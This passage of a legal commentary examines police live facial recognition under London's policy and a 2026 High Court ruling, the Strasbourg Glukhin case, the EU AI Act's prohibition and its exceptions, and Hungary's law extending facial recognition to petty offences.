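Before each use, a senior officer must decide whether it is proportionate, and should refuse permission if the police could achieve the same aim by less intrusive means. The officer must also consider whether the cameras might deter people from a lawful protest. The policy includes a warning that using cameras at a protest may have this effect, but it does not forbid their use there. The police normally announce the cameras in advance and put up signs, which lets people avoid them and makes the surveillance easier to challenge. But this openness can also deter people from protesting. An announcement made under an earlier policy kept Carlo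 away from the Coronation protest.

In 2023 and 2024 the police watchlists held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, examined 130 uses of the cameras between September 2024 and May 2025. The police had scanned about 1.7 million faces, or some 13,000 per use. On average they found 0.06% of the people on the list, or roughly nine people per use.

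Errors are rare by comparison. From 1 January to 10 September 2024, before the current policy, the police had one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned, though false alerts made up 2.1% of all alerts. In the rest of 2024 they had 453 alerts, none of them false. From January to 10 October 2025 they had twelve false alerts, and in four cases officers did not approach the person. These figures are fairly good grounds for not fearing being mistaken for a criminal, but they don't resolve Palmiotto and Menéndez González's objection, because even software that never made a mistake would have to scan everyone.

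### What the 2026 ruling did and did not test

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. It held that the rules on why, who and where worked together to prevent arbitrary decisions, and that the duty to assess proportionality was a real constraint. It singled out the guidance on chilling effects as part of an effective safeguard. It also approved of a rule that the more people a use affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. That rule is in tension with *Bridges*, where the Court of Appeal refused to give the effect on one person more weight because others shared it. The police's policy is closer to Palmiotto and Menéndez González on this point than the case law is.

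The claimants had challenged only the clarity of the policy. They accepted that live recognition could be lawful and did not argue that the police's use of it was disproportionate. The High Court therefore did not decide whether scanning 13,000 people to find nine is necessary in a democratic society. Palmiotto and Menéndez González want courts to ask a similar question, weighing the number of people scanned against the number and seriousness of the crimes prevented. They doubt, for example, that property crime can justify such scanning, and the London list of hotspot offences includes theft and criminal damage.

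Two parts of the High Court's reasoning even support Palmiotto and Menéndez González's argument. A mathematician for the claimants estimated that the police could place cameras in 85% of London, or 62% if one counted only roads and paths. The police put the usable parts of crime hotspots at 7.6%. The court refused to admit the claimants' figures because it saw no inherent connection between the size of the area and whether the policy was clear enough to be law. It also reasoned that adding names to a watchlist made no difference to innocent passers-by, whom the cameras would scan anyway. So a policy can satisfy the quality of law requirement and still expose most of a city to scanning, and rules on who may be put on a watchlist do little to protect everyone else.

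The Commission had asked the High Court to treat live recognition as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020, citing mass surveillance, the sensitivity of the data and the technology's use at protests. The High Court declined because it saw no significant change in the technology. It also noted that taking the data required no physical contact and that the police had no interest in the claimants unless the system made a mistake. It therefore kept live recognition where *Bridges* had ranked it for intrusiveness, between ordinary police photographs and the storage of fingerprints and DNA.

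The judges never mention *Glukhin* in their 231-paragraph judgment. British courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account, and the Strasbourg court had called live recognition "particularly intrusive" three years earlier. The omission matters because the High Court accepted that a more intrusive measure needs a more precise law. *Glukhin* might not have changed the result, since the London policy contains most of the limits that Russian law lacked. But it would have given the Commission a much better argument. It would also have drawn attention to the fact that in London a police officer gives permission, rather than a judge or another independent body.

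The ruling also covers only the cameras the police use now, most of which they move from place to place. The judges refused to speculate about permanent cameras, although the police had recently installed some in Croydon, in south London. A network of fixed cameras would resemble Moscow's more closely, and the finding that each scan is negligible would be harder to defend if the same commuter passed one every day. Writing on the legal blog Inforrm in May 2026, William Page of Birmingham Law School argued that the policy would have to change as such networks spread, and reported that Thompson intended to appeal. The Home Office had closed a consultation on new rules for police use of biometrics in February, two months before the judgment, and Page expected the police's victory to influence the resulting law.

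## What the AI Act allows and forbids

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims of crime, avert attacks and track suspects in serious crimes. Palmiotto and Menéndez González thought these exceptions might meet a "pressing social need", since most concerned law enforcement. That is a weak reason, because the Moscow police were enforcing the law too. Their point about less intrusive methods is better, because ordinary police work may be enough even where the need is pressing.

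Palmiotto and Menéndez González ask which crimes justify facial recognition, and whether the police could use it for crimes against property or only for crimes against people's lives and safety. They mention supermarkets and football stadiums that use it, and the police in Brescia, in northern Italy, who used it in 2018 to catch two men suspected of a burglary. They also ask what "public interest" and "national security" mean, and what status photographs on social media have.

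In their Joint Opinion 5/2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had already gone much further, calling for a general ban on automated recognition of faces and other human features in public spaces. They also saw risks in retrospective searches, warning that identifying people after a political protest would probably have a significant chilling effect. Palmiotto and Menéndez González cite the opinion in a footnote as an example of regulators' concern, but don't discuss the proposed ban. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a full ban on live recognition. It gave this up in the December 2023 deal, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* reports.

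### The ban on live use and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
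- finding or identifying a suspect in one of sixteen types of crime, provided that the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned

The sixteen types, listed in Annex II, include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, sabotage, environmental crime, and trafficking in people, drugs or weapons. The 2021 proposal used the 32 categories of the European arrest warrant, which include fraud and forgery, and only required that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. For live recognition, the Act's list includes organised or armed robbery but not burglary or ordinary theft. The London police's hotspot operations, whose watchlists can include suspected thieves, would be illegal in the EU.

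Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that EU countries define the listed crimes differently. For example, the list includes crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, which Italy had not written into its own criminal law. The same search could therefore be legal in one country and illegal in another. The four-year threshold depends on the maximum sentence in the statute, so it does not exclude a minor offender who could expect a much shorter sentence.

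Even when an exception applies, the police may use live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law permitting it. Countries may permit less than the Act does, or nothing at all. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though Giannini and Tas note that the public cannot see the police entries. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for anyone solely because of a software match. They must also notify two national regulators of each use, and the Commission publishes annual figures.

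Several of these conditions bear on the note's argument. A judge deciding whether a live search is strictly necessary will have to consider whether officers could find the suspect in some other way. The police must also consider the consequences for "all persons concerned", including the scale of those consequences, so the effects on passers-by count. The English Court of Appeal had refused to add up these small intrusions. But the Act still lets the police scan a crowd if the purpose is serious enough. It does not accept the conclusion to which Palmiotto and Menéndez González's argument points, that no rule can contain a technology that scans everyone.

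The ban does not cover the supermarkets and stadiums in the note, unless they are acting for the police. They fall under the EU's general data protection law, which has its own strict rules on biometric data. Article 2(3) of the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, but does not define "national security". A system that the security services share with ordinary detectives is not used exclusively for those purposes, so the Act still applies to it. A police force that wants to use live recognition can no longer rely much on "public interest", because the Act permits only the three listed purposes.

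### Weaker and later rules for retrospective searches

The Act classes retrospective systems as high-risk, which means that the police may use them under certain conditions. Article 26(10) contains the main ones.

| | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Crimes | Sixteen listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
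| Permission | In advance; in an emergency, requested within 24 hours | In advance or requested within 48 hours; none needed to identify a potential suspect for the first time |
| National law permitting the use | Required by the Act | Not required by the Act |
| In application | Since 2 February 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification removes much of the protection, because police probably use retrospective searches most often to put a name to an unknown face. They need no permission for this as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They do need permission to trace an existing suspect through stored footage. In either case, they must record each search in the police file and may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

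Giannini and Tas doubt that retrospective searches should face looser rules than live ones. The police have more material to search and more time to search it, and people may avoid a public event because they fear being identified months later. The delayed arrests of Russian protesters show that this fear has some basis.

None of these conditions applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), its first substantial amendment to the Act. The amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, by sixteen months, according to the National Law Review. Article 26(10) is one of those rules. The EU said it postponed them because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amendment kept the existing bans and added two more, one on AI systems that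 generate intimate images without consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material.

In December 2026, the Act restricts live searches and leaves retrospective ones to national law, the Convention and the Law Enforcement Directive. The directive, which is the EU's data protection law for the police, lets them process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary and the person's rights have appropriate safeguards. Denmark has opt-outs from the Act's rules on police use of remote biometric identification, as does Ireland in some circumstances.

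### Photographs from the internet

The directive also requires a ground for processing biometric data, usually a law that authorises it. Another ground is that the person has "manifestly made public" the data, and Palmiotto and Menéndez González say the Court missed a chance by not addressing it. They cite European regulators, who read the phrase narrowly and require that the person knew everyone, including the authorities, would be able to see the data. A picture posted by a stranger, as Glukhin's may have been, would hardly qualify.

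The European Data Protection Board had gone further before the note appeared. In its April 2023 guidelines on police facial recognition, which the note cites on another point, the Board explains that people who publish a photograph of themselves do not thereby make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. In its view, then, a public profile picture does not by itself permit a facial recognition search. The guidelines do not bind courts, however, and a government can avoid the question by passing a law that authorises the search.

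Palmiotto and Menéndez González connect the problem with Clearview AI, an American company that copied enormous numbers of photographs from social media and other websites and sold police forces access to the database. Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act now addresses that business by banning AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping (automated mass copying) of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. The ban covers companies as well as the police and has applied since February 2025.

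The ban covers only untargeted scraping of facial images, so it does not protect every picture online. An officer may still save photographs of one protester under this rule, because that collection is targeted, and a state may build its database from passport photographs, because that does not involve scraping. It is less clear from the wording whether the police may search a database that somebody else scraped before the ban.

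### The Glukhin case under EU rules

Suppose a man carried the same cardboard figure through the Vienna underground in December 2026, again without giving the notice required by law, and the Austrian police then did everything the Moscow police did.

The officers would begin by taking screenshots from Telegram. The AI Act does not cover this step, because they are only looking at pictures and saving them. Data protection law does apply, and its rules are strict here because the pictures reveal the man's political opinions.

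Next the police would run his face through a database to learn his name. The Act would not stop them at present, and it might not after December 2027 either, if his offence counted as criminal. A picture of the protest is directly linked to the offence, so the police could use the exemption for first identifications and search without permission. Article 26(10) sets no minimum level of seriousness for the offence. The search that the Court found unjustified in *Glukhin* could therefore comply with it, and the protester would have to rely on the Convention or on the directive's test of strict necessity.

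He would have one advantage over Glukhin, who had to persuade the Court that a search had taken place. From December 2027, the police would have to record the search in their file. The Act gives regulators access to that record on request, but Austrian procedure would determine whether the man's lawyer could see it.

Officers would then watch recordings from the stations themselves, which the Act again does not cover. But they would break the Act if they loaded the protester's face into the underground's cameras to find him. He is not a victim or a missing person, he threatens nobody, and failing to give notice of a protest is not among the sixteen types of crime. A judge could not authorise the search even if the police asked. This is the clearest improvement on the position the note describes, since the Court had left the "highest level of justification" undefined.

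The Act would help him little at his trial because it contains no rule excluding evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. The question that Palmiotto and Menéndez González raised about Article 6 of the Convention would therefore remain open.

The Act defines law enforcement by reference to criminal offences, so a government might argue that the ban does not cover petty offences because they are not criminal. Hungary has made this a practical concern.

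### Hungary's law on petty offences

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, changed three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. It banned assemblies that depict or promote homosexuality in breach of the country's child protection law, and made it a petty offence to attend one. It also let the police use facial recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking, rather than only for those punishable by detention. A marcher at Budapest Pride risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros.

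EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by a network of digital rights groups and three partner organisations, describes how the system works. A state forensic institute keeps templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. In its standard procedure, two experts must independently agree that a face matches. For petty offences, the police can bypass the experts. They connect directly to the system, submit a still image, receive codes for the five closest matches and decide for themselves which one is the suspect.

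The Hungarian system seems retrospective rather than live, because it compares single images and does not scan a video feed. But EDRi argues that the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that nobody can escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices, which EDRi quotes, treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Police officers commonly film demonstrations. If an officer sent in a picture during a march and got a name while the marcher was still there, the search would be live in substance.

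That argument is persuasive for a search made on the spot, but less so against the whole law, because Article 5 bans a kind of use and the police could also submit their pictures a week later. EDRi had inferred from the legal texts that the police searched on the spot, and had asked them to confirm how they worked in practice. Its reply is that the law does not rule out live use and frightens people away from protests whether the use is live or not. Both points are true, but the second concerns fundamental rights more than the definition of "real-time".

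EDRi's argument about petty offences is stronger. When the EU's Court of Justice decides whether an offence is criminal, it considers the nature of the offence and the penalty as well as the country's own label. Hungarian data protection law treats proceedings for petty offences as law enforcement, and organising a banned march was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. It would also be absurd if people suspected of trivial offences had less protection from live facial recognition than suspected murderers. But if attending a banned march therefore counts as a "criminal offence" throughout the Act, the police could also use the exemption for first identifications in retrospective searches.

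At first, the European Commission took no position on whether the plan was legal. Its spokesperson said this depended on whether the police used the software live or afterwards, as Sandor Zsiros reported in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, called the plan illegal and a "first big test" of the law. In the autumn, before a Pride march in the city of Pécs, campaigners were still urging the Commission to open infringement proceedings, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. The same article describes the banned Budapest march as the country's biggest anti-government demonstration in years. The threat of facial recognition clearly did not prevent a large turnout, although nobody knows how many people stayed away because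 of it.

The objection based on *Glukhin* is simpler than the one based on the AI Act. The Court had already condemned a retrospective search for a peaceful protester accused of a petty offence, so under the Convention it matters little whether an officer submits the picture during the march or a week later. The government could have answered that the march in its case was banned, whereas Glukhin had only failed to give notice, but it would then have had to defend the ban.

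The ban has since lost most of its legal basis. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that the child protection rule behind it was contrary to EU law. The police accepted that year's Budapest Pride, but the 2025 provisions were still in force in June, when six organisations asked the new government to repeal them (HVG, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*, 2026). They wanted the old facial recognition law back, followed by a public consultation on how serious an offence must be to justify the technology. According to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026), parliament voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October to reform the child protection law. Separate legislation extended facial recognition to petty offences, and it is unclear whether parliament has repealed that extension.
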